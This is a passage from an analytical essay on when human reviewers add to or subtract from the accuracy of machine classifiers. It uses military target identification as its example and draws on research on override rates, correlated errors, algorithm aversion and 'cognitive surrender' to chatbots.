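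The same rates apply to a search for missile launchers among 1 million vehicles, of which 1,000 are launchers. The machine flags 700 launchers and 9,990 other vehicles. Treating every flagged vehicle as a launcher would produce 10,290 errors, counting the 300 missed launchers, whereas calling nothing a launcher would produce 1,000. Neither the machine's flag nor the reviewer's improves accuracy on its own. If a vehicle counts as a launcher only when both flag it, 490 launchers and about 100 other vehicles remain, and the errors fall to 610.

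Requiring both to agree can therefore be a very good rule for rare targets, although the pair detects only 49% of launchers while either party alone detects 70%. The rule also depends on the second flag being independent of the first. In the medical example it is, because the machine uses laboratory results and the doctor uses observations at the bedside. If the reviewer instead looked at the machine's own picture and repeated half of its false alarms, about 5,000 false flags would survive. Even if the reviewer confirmed all 700 launchers, only 12% of the vehicles they agreed on would be launchers. An officer who assumed independence would think the figure was above 80%.

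### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of private information. A formula predicts that a certain person will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that the person has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, and someone who has just broken a leg almost certainly won't go, so the observer should override the formula. A convoy notice is the same kind of information.

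The objection to broken-leg exceptions is that people find too many of them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" when they operate freely (quoted by the website CogSci Summaries). They concluded that overall accuracy is higher when the judge relies only on the statistical prediction. Meehl's 1954 book had already reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians with formulas. The formula did at least as well in every one, although in several the clinician had information that the formula lacked. Most of these studies did not test whether a clinician who has seen the formula's answer should ever change it, but they do show that extra information does not guarantee better judgments.

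The worked example above, with 1,000 vehicles that each have a 95% probability of being military, suggests why. Suppose the reviewer finds 10 real broken legs, all civilian vehicles on a convoy list. Overriding those corrects 10 labels. The reviewer also sees something odd about 40 other vehicles, and the odd features are about 6 times as common among the civilian vehicles in the group as among the military ones. That is evidence that the 40 are civilian, but not enough to justify overriding them, because 30 of them are still military. Overriding all 50 vehicles corrects 20 labels and makes 30 correct ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94%.

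### Testing for private information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether a human has information that an algorithm lacks, which comparing their accuracy can't show. The test pairs cases for which the algorithm receives identical inputs. If the human has no other information, any difference between the human's two judgments in a pair is unrelated to the truth, so swapping them should be as likely to remove errors as to add them. The test swaps judgments at random within pairs, recounts the errors, and repeats this many times. If the human's real judgments contain fewer errors than almost all of the swapped versions, the human can distinguish cases that the algorithm can't.

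Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, combines nine characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. Physicians decided whom to admit. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient had an adverse outcome, meaning they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to come back within 30 days of being sent home.

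By that standard the physicians were right about 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right about 79%. The physicians were cautious and admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those who had an adverse outcome. Yet they did have extra information. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the patient with the adverse outcome was the one they had admitted. This would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The extra information may have included whether a patient was taking blood-thinning medication, which makes bleeding worse. The score doesn't include this, but a physician can ask about it.

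So a human can be far less accurate than an algorithm and still have information it lacks. But the test does not measure how much accuracy that information could add. Based on the published rates, the proportion of patients sent home was roughly 24 times as high among those without an adverse outcome as among those with one, but the proportion admitted was only about 1.3 times as high among those with one as among those without. Physicians could therefore improve on the most accurate score rule mainly for patients who scored above 7 but whom they sent home. The p-value can be tiny even if there are very few such patients.

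Alur and colleagues point out that the test can match cases on the algorithm's prediction instead of its inputs. For a target reviewer, matching vehicles on the machine's score would test whether the reviewer adds anything to this particular machine, including by seeing the image better. Matching them on everything the machine received would test whether the reviewer has information the machine lacks. Matching on the score is more practical, because no two images are identical and the method works poorly with complex inputs. The test also doesn't allow for decisions that affect the outcome, which is a problem when one of the decisions destroys the vehicle.

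Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can tell apart, then use human judgment to distinguish the cases within each group. In their data, the algorithms were often better than people on average, but human judgment improved predictions for specific cases that could be identified in advance. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) notes that the choice of class affects what a result shows about human expertise. If the class contains only simple algorithms, for example, people may do well just by making better use of the same inputs.

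### How much of the value people obtain

Guo and colleagues published a framework in 2025 for measuring how much information a human adds to a machine's output. An analyst fits one statistical model that predicts the truth from the machine's output and a second that also uses the human's decision, then compares the payoffs from acting on each one's predictions.

They tested this on chest X-rays, using the results of two blood tests as the truth. Radiologists' written reports added information to each of five image models, and each model added information to the reports. But they measured the value of that information by the squared error of a probability, not by the share of correct labels. A cue that lowers the probability of "military" from 95% to 66% counts as valuable by that measure, although it changes no label. The result shows that the radiologists' reports contained something the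 models missed, but not that a radiologist should have overridden any diagnosis.

The value is also what an ideal decider could obtain, as *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a forerunner of this work, notes. Real deciders can fall far short of it. Guo and colleagues re-analysed judgments by 5,524 people on whether videos were deepfakes. The machine's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. When people saw the machine's predictions before giving a final answer, their answers contained only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone contained. The machine made more use of flickering faces, while people made more use of whether someone in the video had dark skin, so each used information that the other neglected.

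In their own experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing a machine's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house so that people could not interpret them. One machine used all six facts, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people understood. The two were almost equally accurate, but the first had more than twice as much to add to people's judgments, worth 4.6 percentage points of error against 2.0 for an ideal decider. In practice, people's error fell by 6.2 points with the first machine and 6.0 with the second. (Both figures can exceed the ideal ones because the ideal decider starts by making the best possible use of people's first guesses, which leaves less room for improvement.)

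When the display highlighted the facts that gave the first machine information people had not used, their error fell by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary explanation. Because Guo and colleagues built the missing information into the task and gave it to the machine, the experiment is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

Hemmer and colleagues tested the reverse arrangement, also with house prices. Their model used a table of data, while people saw the model's suggestion and a photograph of the house, which the model didn't have. The combination was more accurate than either alone. People can therefore benefit from information the model lacks, at least when it is right in front of them and easy to interpret.

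### What a target reviewer might know

A reviewer of proposed targets could have private information. Another sensor might show the vehicle from a different angle or pick up its radio signals. A patrol may have reported on the area an hour ago. A deconfliction list might include the vehicle, if an aid organisation has told the military where and when its convoys will travel. The table shows how such facts would change the 95% probability of a "military" label. The ratios are invented, and each applies to vehicles with the same machine output.

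| What the reviewer learns | Times as common for civilian vehicles | Remaining probability of "military" |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's own picture and score | 1 | 95% |
| A second camera shows no weapons | 4 | 83% |
| A patrol saw families leaving by this road | 10 | 66% |
| A relief convoy is on the list for this road at this time | 200 | 9% |

Only the convoy entry justifies an override by itself. The camera and the patrol report would justify one together if they were independent, since they would then leave a 32% probability. The reviewer in the first row has no private information. They may still see something in the picture that the machine missed, but then they need the unshared errors and informative confidence discussed in the previous two sections.

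Whether a source counts as private depends on what the machine receives. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that in the Iran war the US military has fed data from satellites, signals intelligence and other sources into targeting software, where AI tools flag potential targets. If a radio intercept helped produce the recommendation, a reviewer who cites the same intercept counts it twice. Written reports may not stay private for long either. *ComplLLM* (2026) builds on Guo and colleagues' framework by training language models to find information in text that existing decisions have not used.

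It makes sense to give the machine any source it can use, such as a deconfliction list, because software can check every vehicle against the list and a person may forget to. The reviewer then contributes information that is too recent, too unusual or too hard to digitise for the system to include.

Reviewers may not have even that. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses raised the problem at a congressional hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. One of them, Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*), said that the people who approve recommendations often lack the information, time or ability to challenge them. This is her assessment, not a measurement of how often it happens. ARI, an advocacy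 group, has similarly asked Congress to require that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

Both demands concern the marginal value of the reviewer's information, which has to be calculated from what the reviewer sees before deciding, not from what is stored at headquarters. The cue that was 30 times as common among civilian vehicles was worth 1.1 percentage points when the reviewer checked all 1,000 vehicles for it. If the reviewer has time to check only one vehicle in five, chosen at random, the cue is worth about 0.2 points.

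## Why the gain shrinks as the machine becomes more accurate

A reviewer who improves today's classifier may add almost nothing to a better one, or may make it worse. A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, so the reviewer has less to correct. Its labels are also more likely to be right, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence for each override. These two effects follow from the arithmetic of overrides. The machine's remaining errors may be on vehicles that people find hard too, but that depends on how the machine has improved.

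### The same reviewer with better machines

The reviewer who overrides 60% of the machine's errors and 5% of its right answers has a sensitivity to wrong labels of about 1.9. If this sensitivity stays the same as the machine improves, the reviewer can either keep overriding at the same rates or choose the best criterion for each machine. The table compares the two.

| Machine's accuracy | Change with h = 60% and f = 5% | Change with the best criterion | Net share of the machine's errors removed with the best criterion |
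|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +8.0 points | +8.0 points | 40% |
| 90% | +1.5 points | +2.6 points | 26% |
| 95% | −1.75 points | +0.8 points | 16% |
| 99% | −4.35 points | +0.03 points | 3% |

The unadjusted reviewer's ratio of h to f is 12, so the reviewer improves accuracy only while the machine's accuracy is below 12/13, or 92.3%. Above that, the reviewer does more harm as the machine improves. A 99% accurate machine mislabels 100 of 10,000 vehicles, and the reviewer corrects 60 of those labels but makes 495 correct ones wrong. With a perfect machine, the reviewer would lower accuracy by 5 points, the full false override rate.

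A reviewer who always uses the best criterion never lowers accuracy on average, but their gain falls towards zero as the machine becomes more accurate. They should override the 80% accurate machine when their evidence is at least 4 times as common with wrong labels as with right ones, but for the 99% accurate machine it must be at least 99 times as common. Few errors produce evidence that strong, so the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 59% to 7%.

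The gain shrinks mostly because a more accurate machine leaves fewer errors to correct. Per 10,000 labels, the 80% accurate machine makes 2,000 errors, and the best criterion removes a net 800 of them, or 40%. The 99% accurate machine makes only 100 errors. Removing 40% of those would raise accuracy by 0.4 points, but the best criterion removes only about 3 errors. The smaller number of errors reduces the gain by a factor of 20, and the need for stronger evidence before overriding the machine reduces it by a further factor of 12.

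If the remaining errors are also harder to spot, the gain is even smaller. With a 99% accurate machine, a reviewer whose sensitivity to wrong labels is 1 should override less than one label in a million.

### Seeing how sure the machine was

The reviewer in that table sees only the machine's label. A reviewer who also sees its score can do better, because an accurate machine's errors are mostly in cases where the score is near the cutoff.

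Take the earlier reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5, whose evidence is independent of the machine's within each class. Half the vehicles are military.

| Machine's sensitivity | Machine's accuracy alone | Gain from the ideal combination of both scores | Net share of the machine's errors removed by the combination | Best gain if the reviewer sees only the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.3% | 8.2 points | 36% | 6.2 points |
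| 2 | 84.1% | 5.3 points | 33% | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 93.3% | 2.0 points | 30% | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.6 points | 28% | 0.03 points |

The gain from combining the scores still shrinks as the machine becomes more accurate, but almost entirely because the machine makes fewer errors. The share of those errors that combining removes falls slowly and, in this model, never drops below 24%.

For the machine with a sensitivity of 4, about 73% of wrong labels have scores within half a standard deviation of the threshold, compared with 4.5% of right labels. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by 2.7 to 1 among these close calls, but by 43 to 1 overall, so the human can justify changing a close call with much weaker evidence. Letting the human see the score increases the gain by about a third with the least accurate machine and about 18-fold with the most accurate one.

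### When the remaining errors are shared

These figures are optimistic because they assume independent evidence. At an evidence correlation of 0.4, about what Steyvers and colleagues estimated for people and image classifiers, the ideal combination adds 4.2 points to the least accurate machine in the table but only 0.1 points to the machine with a sensitivity of 3. The gain reaches zero at a machine sensitivity of 3.75, or 97.0% accuracy, where the human's sensitivity divided by the machine's equals the correlation. With the same reviewer, the gain would reach zero at 89.4% machine accuracy if the correlation were 0.6, and at 99.4% if it were 0.3.

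The correlation may also rise as the machine improves. Suppose part of the noise in each party's evidence comes from something in the image, such as smoke, and the rest is the party's own. If the machine reduces its own noise, the noise from the image makes up more of what is left. Starting from a sensitivity of 2 and a correlation of 0.4, a machine that eliminated all of its own noise would reach a sensitivity of 2.74, and the correlation would rise to 0.55. The machine would then be 91.5% accurate, and the reviewer would have nothing to add because they would be looking at the same image with extra noise.

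If a machine improves in some other way, such as by learning to use features that people ignore, its errors could become less correlated with people's. The measurements described earlier don't show a general rise in error overlap as vision models become more accurate. Shared errors are therefore a possible reason the gain shrinks, while the other two causes are unavoidable.

Reviewers can also do harm by misjudging how much their evidence overlaps with the machine's. Amin and colleagues model people who show correlation neglect, which means they treat the machine's output as independent of their own evidence even when both use the same cues. The benefit of giving such a person the machine's output is the value of the new information minus a penalty for misusing it.

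When the overlap is low, the person and machine together outperform either alone until the machine becomes so accurate that it does better by itself. At intermediate overlap, a weak machine makes the person less accurate, a stronger one helps, and a very strong one does better alone. When the overlap is high, the pair is never the best option, so as the machine improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the machine alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that machines will eventually do better alone if they keep improving and people get no better at using them.

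In the vehicle model, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 who sees the machine's score but ignores a correlation of 0.4 improves accuracy only until the machine is about 90% accurate. When the machine is 93.3% accurate, this reviewer lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, while an ideal combination would raise it by 0.1 points.

### A machine too reliable to overrule

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, describe an Israeli dairy where the control-room operator does best by never overriding the alerts. A sensor alerts the control room when a milk container is empty, and the operator starts a cleaning cycle that pumps in detergent. If the sensor has short-circuited and the container still holds milk, the detergent ruins it. Such false alerts occur about once a month across 30 containers, while each container produces 4.8 genuine alerts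 a day, so an alert is right about 99.975% of the time.

Operators estimated that they could tell whether a container was empty 90% of the time, by remembering when they last filled it. But when an operator with that accuracy doubts an alert, the alert is still right 99.775% of the time. Checking a container that is empty costs 750 shekels in lost production, while cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. The expected cost of a needless check after a doubted alert is therefore about 748 shekels, compared with about 11 for obeying, so the operator should always obey.

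Under the break-even rule with unequal costs, the operator needs a ratio of almost 600 but has only 9. An operator who recognised full and empty containers equally well would have to be right 99.8% of the time before their doubts justified a check.

This calculation uses the operator's average accuracy, so it leaves out the possibility of a broken leg. The researchers asked five employees about a scenario in which the shift manager had filled the container half an hour before the false alert and was then away from the control room. A full container lasts about four hours, so anyone who knew when it had been filled would have had far better evidence than an operator's usual recollection. The control-room operator thought the worker in the scenario had little responsibility for the loss. The other four said the worker had high or full responsibility, and the shift supervisor said the worker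 should have called the shift manager.

This analysis uses the measure of responsibility from Douer and Meyer's *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). The human's responsibility is the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's output is known. It is zero for the dairy operator who always obeys the machine. Douer and Meyer apply the measure to autonomous weapons and find that the human's share is often low even when the human performs major functions. They argue that general policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. Their model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how the human and machine perform.

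Responsibility measures the reviewer's influence, which can be harmful. Suppose a 99% accurate machine gives both labels equally often and the reviewer overrides both at the same rate. A reviewer who uses the best criterion has a responsibility of about 1%. A reviewer who keeps h at 60% and f at 5% has a responsibility of 31% and lowers accuracy by 4.35 points.

### Experiments with stronger and weaker machines

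The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues is the broadest test of whether people add less to stronger machines. On average, people and machines working together fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 (Hedges' g). The table shows that the results differed sharply depending on whether the person or the machine performed better alone.

| Human and machine together, compared with | Human better alone (121 results) | Machine better alone (249 results) |
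|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | +0.46 | −0.54 |
| The machine alone | +2.20 | −0.53 |
| The human alone | +0.40 | +0.74 |

Where the machine was better alone, reviewers could have avoided the loss by accepting every label, so they must have changed too many right answers or failed to recognise the wrong ones. This matches the pattern of the unadjusted reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust themselves.

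The people in those experiments already outperformed the machine, so much of the +2.20 gain over the machine alone could have come from switching it off. The +0.46 gain over the people alone is more relevant to complementary performance, because it shows that using the machine still improved accuracy.

The review tests how accurate the machine is relative to people, so it does not isolate the effect of the machine's own accuracy. The machine was 73% accurate in both the hotel review and bird experiments described earlier, and only the people's accuracy differed. The review also compares different experiments, so something else about the tasks could explain part of the difference in results. A shortfall of 0.54 could be one percentage point in one experiment and ten in another, depending on how much scores vary.

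The individual results vary too much to rule out a useful reviewer. Among 315 results for accuracy in decision tasks, the human and machine together beat the machine alone in 165, or 52%, though this includes tasks where the human was better than the machine. The pair's shortfall against the better of the two working alone also disappeared over time, from 0.56 in studies published in 2020 and 0.47 in 2021 to slightly positive results in 2022 and 2023 that were indistinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments that produce a gain.

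In the 2026 follow-up on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, the shortfall shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20 when 8 outliers among the 54 experiments are removed. Results were better when the human and machine handled different parts of a task. People also gained more from the machine when it was stronger than they were, but that doesn't show how much they improved the machine's performance. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers covered only 30 papers at each stage in their final check, so errors may remain.

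In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and argue that most of the experiments gave people little chance to adapt. In a typical study, participants judged 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included feedback conditions. Compared with the better of the human or the machine alone, the average result for the two together was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither was clearly different from zero.

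The difference between studies with and without feedback was larger when the machine explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No study compared the two conditions directly, so these differences could have other causes. But they fit the idea that people lower accuracy partly because they don't know how to adjust their criterion.

Feedback also becomes less useful as the machine improves. Over 30 cases, an 80% accurate machine makes 6 errors on average, while a 99% accurate machine makes 0.3. About three quarters of people reviewing 30 cases from the more accurate machine would see no errors, so they could learn to leave its labels alone but not which ones to change.

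Berger and colleagues found something similar in three studies with data on individual cases. Participants learned to follow a more accurate machine when they had informative signals about it. Learning this can stop a reviewer from reducing accuracy, but to improve accuracy the reviewer must also learn to recognise the machine's errors.

### When reviewing a very accurate machine still pays

The assumption that the reviewer's sensitivity to wrong labels stays the same or falls may not hold, because some of an accurate machine's remaining errors may be obvious to a person. For the reviewer to remove a net 40% of the errors from a 99% accurate machine, as with the 80% accurate one, that sensitivity would have to rise from 1.9 to about 3.1.

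A few absurd errors would also be enough for a useful gain. Suppose 30 of the machine's 100 errors in 10,000 labels are as obvious as a school bus labelled a tank, and no right label looks that wrong. A reviewer who overrides only those 30 raises accuracy from 99% to 99.3%, about nine times the gain in the first table. The two bell curves don't include a separate group of obvious errors. But the reviewer must be very selective, because wrongly overriding 0.3% of the right labels would cancel the gain.

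Such errors do occur, as with some of the distorted photographs described earlier. The chest X-ray study by Guo and colleagues is weaker evidence. Radiologists' reports added information to all five models, but the best model was only slightly more informative than the others, so the result is little help in judging whether the human contribution survives a large improvement in the machine.

The machine may also be less accurate in the field than on a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, which changes the value of a in the break-even rule. If a machine scores 99% on a benchmark but only 90% in the field, the reviewer with h = 60% and f = 5% adds 1.5 points instead of losing the 4.35 expected from the benchmark score. A reviewer who chose the best criterion for a 99% accurate machine would override too rarely in the field and add only 0.7 of the 2.6 points available.

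How much a reviewer can add depends on why the machine is less accurate. Smoke or poor cameras could make the reviewer less accurate too, and if the reviewer's sensitivity to wrong labels fell to 1, the best possible gain would be only about 0.13 points. If the classifier fails because its training data didn't include a local type of truck, a reviewer who knows the truck can correct much more.

Even a machine that keeps its accuracy can have low precision when military vehicles are rare. If it is right on 99% of each class but only 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military, half of its 198 "military" labels are wrong. If the reviewer checks only those labels, and still corrects 60% of the wrong ones (h) and overturns 5% of the right ones (f), they remove about 59 errors and add about 5, which raises accuracy from 99% to about 99.5%. This assumes that civilian vehicles mislabeled as military are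 no harder for the reviewer than the machine's other errors.

Even a tiny gain can matter when errors can kill people. Over a million vehicles, the reviewer who uses the best criterion with a 99% accurate machine corrects about 700 wrong labels and changes about 370 correct ones to wrong. This leaves about 330 fewer errors, or one fewer for every 3,000 vehicles reviewed. At 30 seconds per vehicle, preventing one error takes about 25 hours of work, which may be worthwhile if the error would have been an attack on a bus.

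If wrongful attacks count for more than lost valid ones, the unadjusted reviewer can do more good than harm even while lowering accuracy. Suppose this reviewer may only veto "military" labels, 99% of which are right. Out of 10,000 such labels, the reviewer prevents 60 wrongful attacks and gives up 495 valid ones, which lowers accuracy by 4.35 points. The vetoes are still worthwhile if a wrongful attack is more than 8.25 times as bad as a lost valid one. If it is 20 times as bad, they achieve about 98% of the greatest benefit possible for a reviewer with the same sensitivity.

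## How people override in experiments

The ideal reviewer described in the last few sections knows how accurate the machine is, how accurate they are and how much evidence the two share, but real reviewers have to guess all three. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer to every case, so the researcher can calculate how well each reviewer could have done with the same machine and compare that with how well they did.

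### Measuring the shortfall

Researchers usually measure the sensitivity of the person alone, the aid alone, and the person using the aid. They can then compare the third with the best possible combination of the first two, and with simple strategies such as always following the aid or tossing a coin whenever the person and the aid disagree.

Wiczorek and Meyer ran an experiment with 80 students at Tel Aviv University. The students saw vertical bars on a screen and decided from their length whether to reject a product as faulty. Half the products were faulty. After practising and then working without an aid, each student made 200 decisions with one of two aids, which showed a red cue for "sort out" or a green one for "pass". One aid was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. The researchers designed the bars so that the students' own accuracy would fall between the two, at 80% (a sensitivity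 of about 1.68).

The experiment measured how much a person uses an aid by how far the cue moves their criterion. Someone who uses the aid needs less evidence to reject a product after a red cue and more after a green one. If the aid's errors are unrelated to the length of the bar, the best shift is the logarithm of the aid's odds of being right, divided by the person's sensitivity. For a person with a sensitivity of 1.68, that is 1.3 standard deviations with the 90% aid and 0.5 with the 70% aid. The table shows the accuracy that this person would reach.

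| Strategy | With the 90% aid | With the 70% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 80% | 80% |
| Toss a coin at each disagreement | 85% | 75% |
| Always follow the aid | 90% | 70% |
| Shift the criterion by 0.5 | 88.3% | 82.7% |
| Shift the criterion by 1.3 | 91.8% | 78.5% |

A shift of 0.5 is ideal with the weaker aid. With the stronger aid, the same shift makes the person less accurate than the aid alone, though still much more accurate than they would be without it.

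The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study relied too little on the 90% aid. Their confidence in their own unaided decisions was about as high as their trust in the aid, although the aid was clearly better. All of them had received feedback during training, and those who continued to receive it afterwards relied more on the 90% aid and made more accurate decisions with it.

Students also used the 70% aid, with or without continued feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse because the students were more accurate than the aid. But a less accurate aid can still provide useful evidence, and a person who uses the 70% aid a little gains 2.7 percentage points in the table. In this model, using the aid does harm only if the person's criterion moves by more than about 1.1.

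Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, review research by Bartlett and McCarley, among others, and describe the same problem as a general pattern. People depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as they should, so they fall further short of the best possible performance. This is in addition to the effect calculated in the previous section, that the reviewer has less to contribute as the machine improves.

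### Rejecting good advice

Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision, with an aid that recommended which way to turn. The aid was right 87% of the time, and the students followed it 71% of the time. Out of every 100 recommendations, they rejected 29, of which at most 13 were wrong and at least 16 were right. If every rejection meant turning the other way, the students were right at most 84% of the time, compared with the 87% they would have achieved by always following the aid.

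The students had learned a navigation rule that a ship should pass behind the other one, which usually means turning right. They followed 89% of the recommendations to turn right, but only 63% of the recommendations to turn left. When they rejected the aid in favour of the rule, the ships passed much closer to each other. A target reviewer might similarly override a label because it conflicts with a rule of thumb, such as "armour doesn't move by day", even though the machine has already outperformed that rule.

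In the first of their own two experiments, Pharmer and colleagues changed the aid to take the navigation rule into account, and told 72 students that it did. The students followed this aid more often than students had followed the earlier one, and steered more safely. But the researchers changed the aid and the instructions together, so the students may have followed the aid more because it agreed with the rule more often, rather than because they understood it better.

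Overriding too often raises both rates in the break-even rule, the correction rate h and the false override rate f, but it raises f by a larger factor. Take the reviewer who overrides 60% of a 90% accurate machine's errors and 5% of its right answers. If this reviewer becomes overconfident and lowers their criterion by half a standard deviation, h rises to 77% and f to 13%. In 1,000 vehicles, they correct 17 more errors but make 68 more right labels wrong, so accuracy falls from 91.5% to 86.4%.

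It is less clear that overconfidence causes this. If it did, the most confident people should rely on the aid least. Wiczorek and Meyer found no such relationship, although students who trusted the aid more did rely on it more. However, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by De Vries and colleagues in which the difference between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted who took control. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Asking reviewers whether they trust the classifier is therefore a poor way to predict how often they will override it.

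Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people think of the aid as a teammate and divide the decisions with it, without working out who should have the final say. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work by Kneeland and colleagues that fits this idea, in which people often seemed to switch between the aid and their own judgment from case to case instead of combining the two. Switching at random, such as by tossing a coin at each disagreement, can never be more accurate than relying on the better of the two.

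### When the case is hard

A reviewer should rely more on the machine when they find a vehicle difficult, unless it is equally difficult for the machine. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do this.

Zhang and colleagues had students decide within two seconds whether a shape was closer to a circle or to an ellipse. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%, which is no better than guessing. In the first experiment, students used each aid in a separate session. On hard shapes, they were 8 percentage points more accurate when the aid was right than when it was wrong. On easy shapes the difference was only 4 points, so the aid influenced them more when they needed help.

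The 82% aid improved accuracy on hard shapes by only about one point over working alone (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 3 points). In the second experiment, where the aids appeared in random order, the 82% aid clearly improved accuracy on hard shapes and made no difference on easy ones. (The paper's discussion says that reliability had no significant effect on accuracy in this experiment, but its reported results show one.) The 50% aid did not help in either experiment, and students responded more slowly with it than with no aid.

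Zhang and colleagues left 4 of the 36 students out of the first analysis because those 4 were right less than half the time on hard shapes when the 82% aid was wrong. The researchers took the low scores as a sign of inattention, but students who followed the aid almost blindly would also score low. The results therefore probably understate how often people follow the aid when it is wrong.

In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, students followed the ship aid less on harder problems, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found in their first. This was probably because the ship aid made more errors on those problems and the students lost trust in it. Zhang and colleagues had set their aid's reliability separately from the difficulty of the shapes. Smoke and darkness make a vehicle harder to identify for both the reviewer and the classifier, so target identification is probably closer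 to the ship experiment. Following the classifier less on hard cases isn't necessarily a mistake then, but it is one if the reviewer's accuracy drops further than the classifier's.

In principle, showing the reviewer the machine's confidence in each label could help. With a very accurate machine, it could increase the reviewer's gain many times over, as calculated in the previous section. In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues displayed the aid's confidence next to its recommendation for half the students, but this brought no benefit. The gain from a confidence display therefore depends on people knowing how to use it.

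### Following an answer once seen

In other experiments, people rejected too few wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

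Participants who could consult the chatbot did so on more than half of the puzzles. Compared with people working alone, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting a machine's answer with little scrutiny. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had made errors. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or were less inclined to think hard.

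The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted 93% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They therefore rejected 7% of the right answers (f) and 20% of the wrong ones (h), a ratio h/f of 2.9. Even if they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one, people with these rates could improve on a machine only if it was less than 74% accurate.

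If the machine were 90% accurate, they would correct 20 errors and spoil 63 right answers in every 1,000. So even people who accept almost everything would do better to accept more, because they reject wrong answers not much more often than right ones. If they became more sceptical and rejected more of both in the same proportion, they would do even more harm.

Shaw and Nave expected people to rely on the chatbot more under time pressure because they would have less time to think. To test this, their second experiment gave half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Time pressure lowered accuracy overall. Correct answers from the chatbot made up for some of this loss, while wrong answers lowered accuracy with or without a time limit.

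So more time alone probably won't make a reviewer catch the machine's errors, although a reviewer does need some time to catch them. Zhang and colleagues cite a related result by Rieger and Manzey, in which an aid offset some of the harm done by time pressure, but people using it were still less accurate than the aid alone.

Incentives and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. PsyPost reports that the share of wrong answers people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. If they still rejected 7% of right answers, the ratio of the two rates would be 6, enough to improve on a machine that is up to 86% accurate. The same participants got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A target reviewer may not get such feedback, because the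 truth about a vehicle may emerge weeks later or never.

These results come from members of the public solving puzzles, whose answers can be checked by working through the problem. A reviewer looking at a blurred vehicle can't check the label that way, which might make a wrong label harder to reject. But the reviewer may see at a glance that a "tank" is a bus, whereas the participants had to solve a puzzle to know that the chatbot was wrong. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to target identification, but h and f can be calculated separately there in the same way.

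### How seeing the answer creates shared errors

Deferring to the machine can reduce the reviewer's contribution in two ways. The first is accepting some labels without looking. If the reviewer with h = 60% and f = 5% does this in a random half of cases, both rates halve. The ratio of h to f stays at 12, so the reviewer still helps, but the gain drops from 1.5 percentage points to 0.75. Skipping cases at random can't make a good reviewer and the machine less accurate together than the machine alone.

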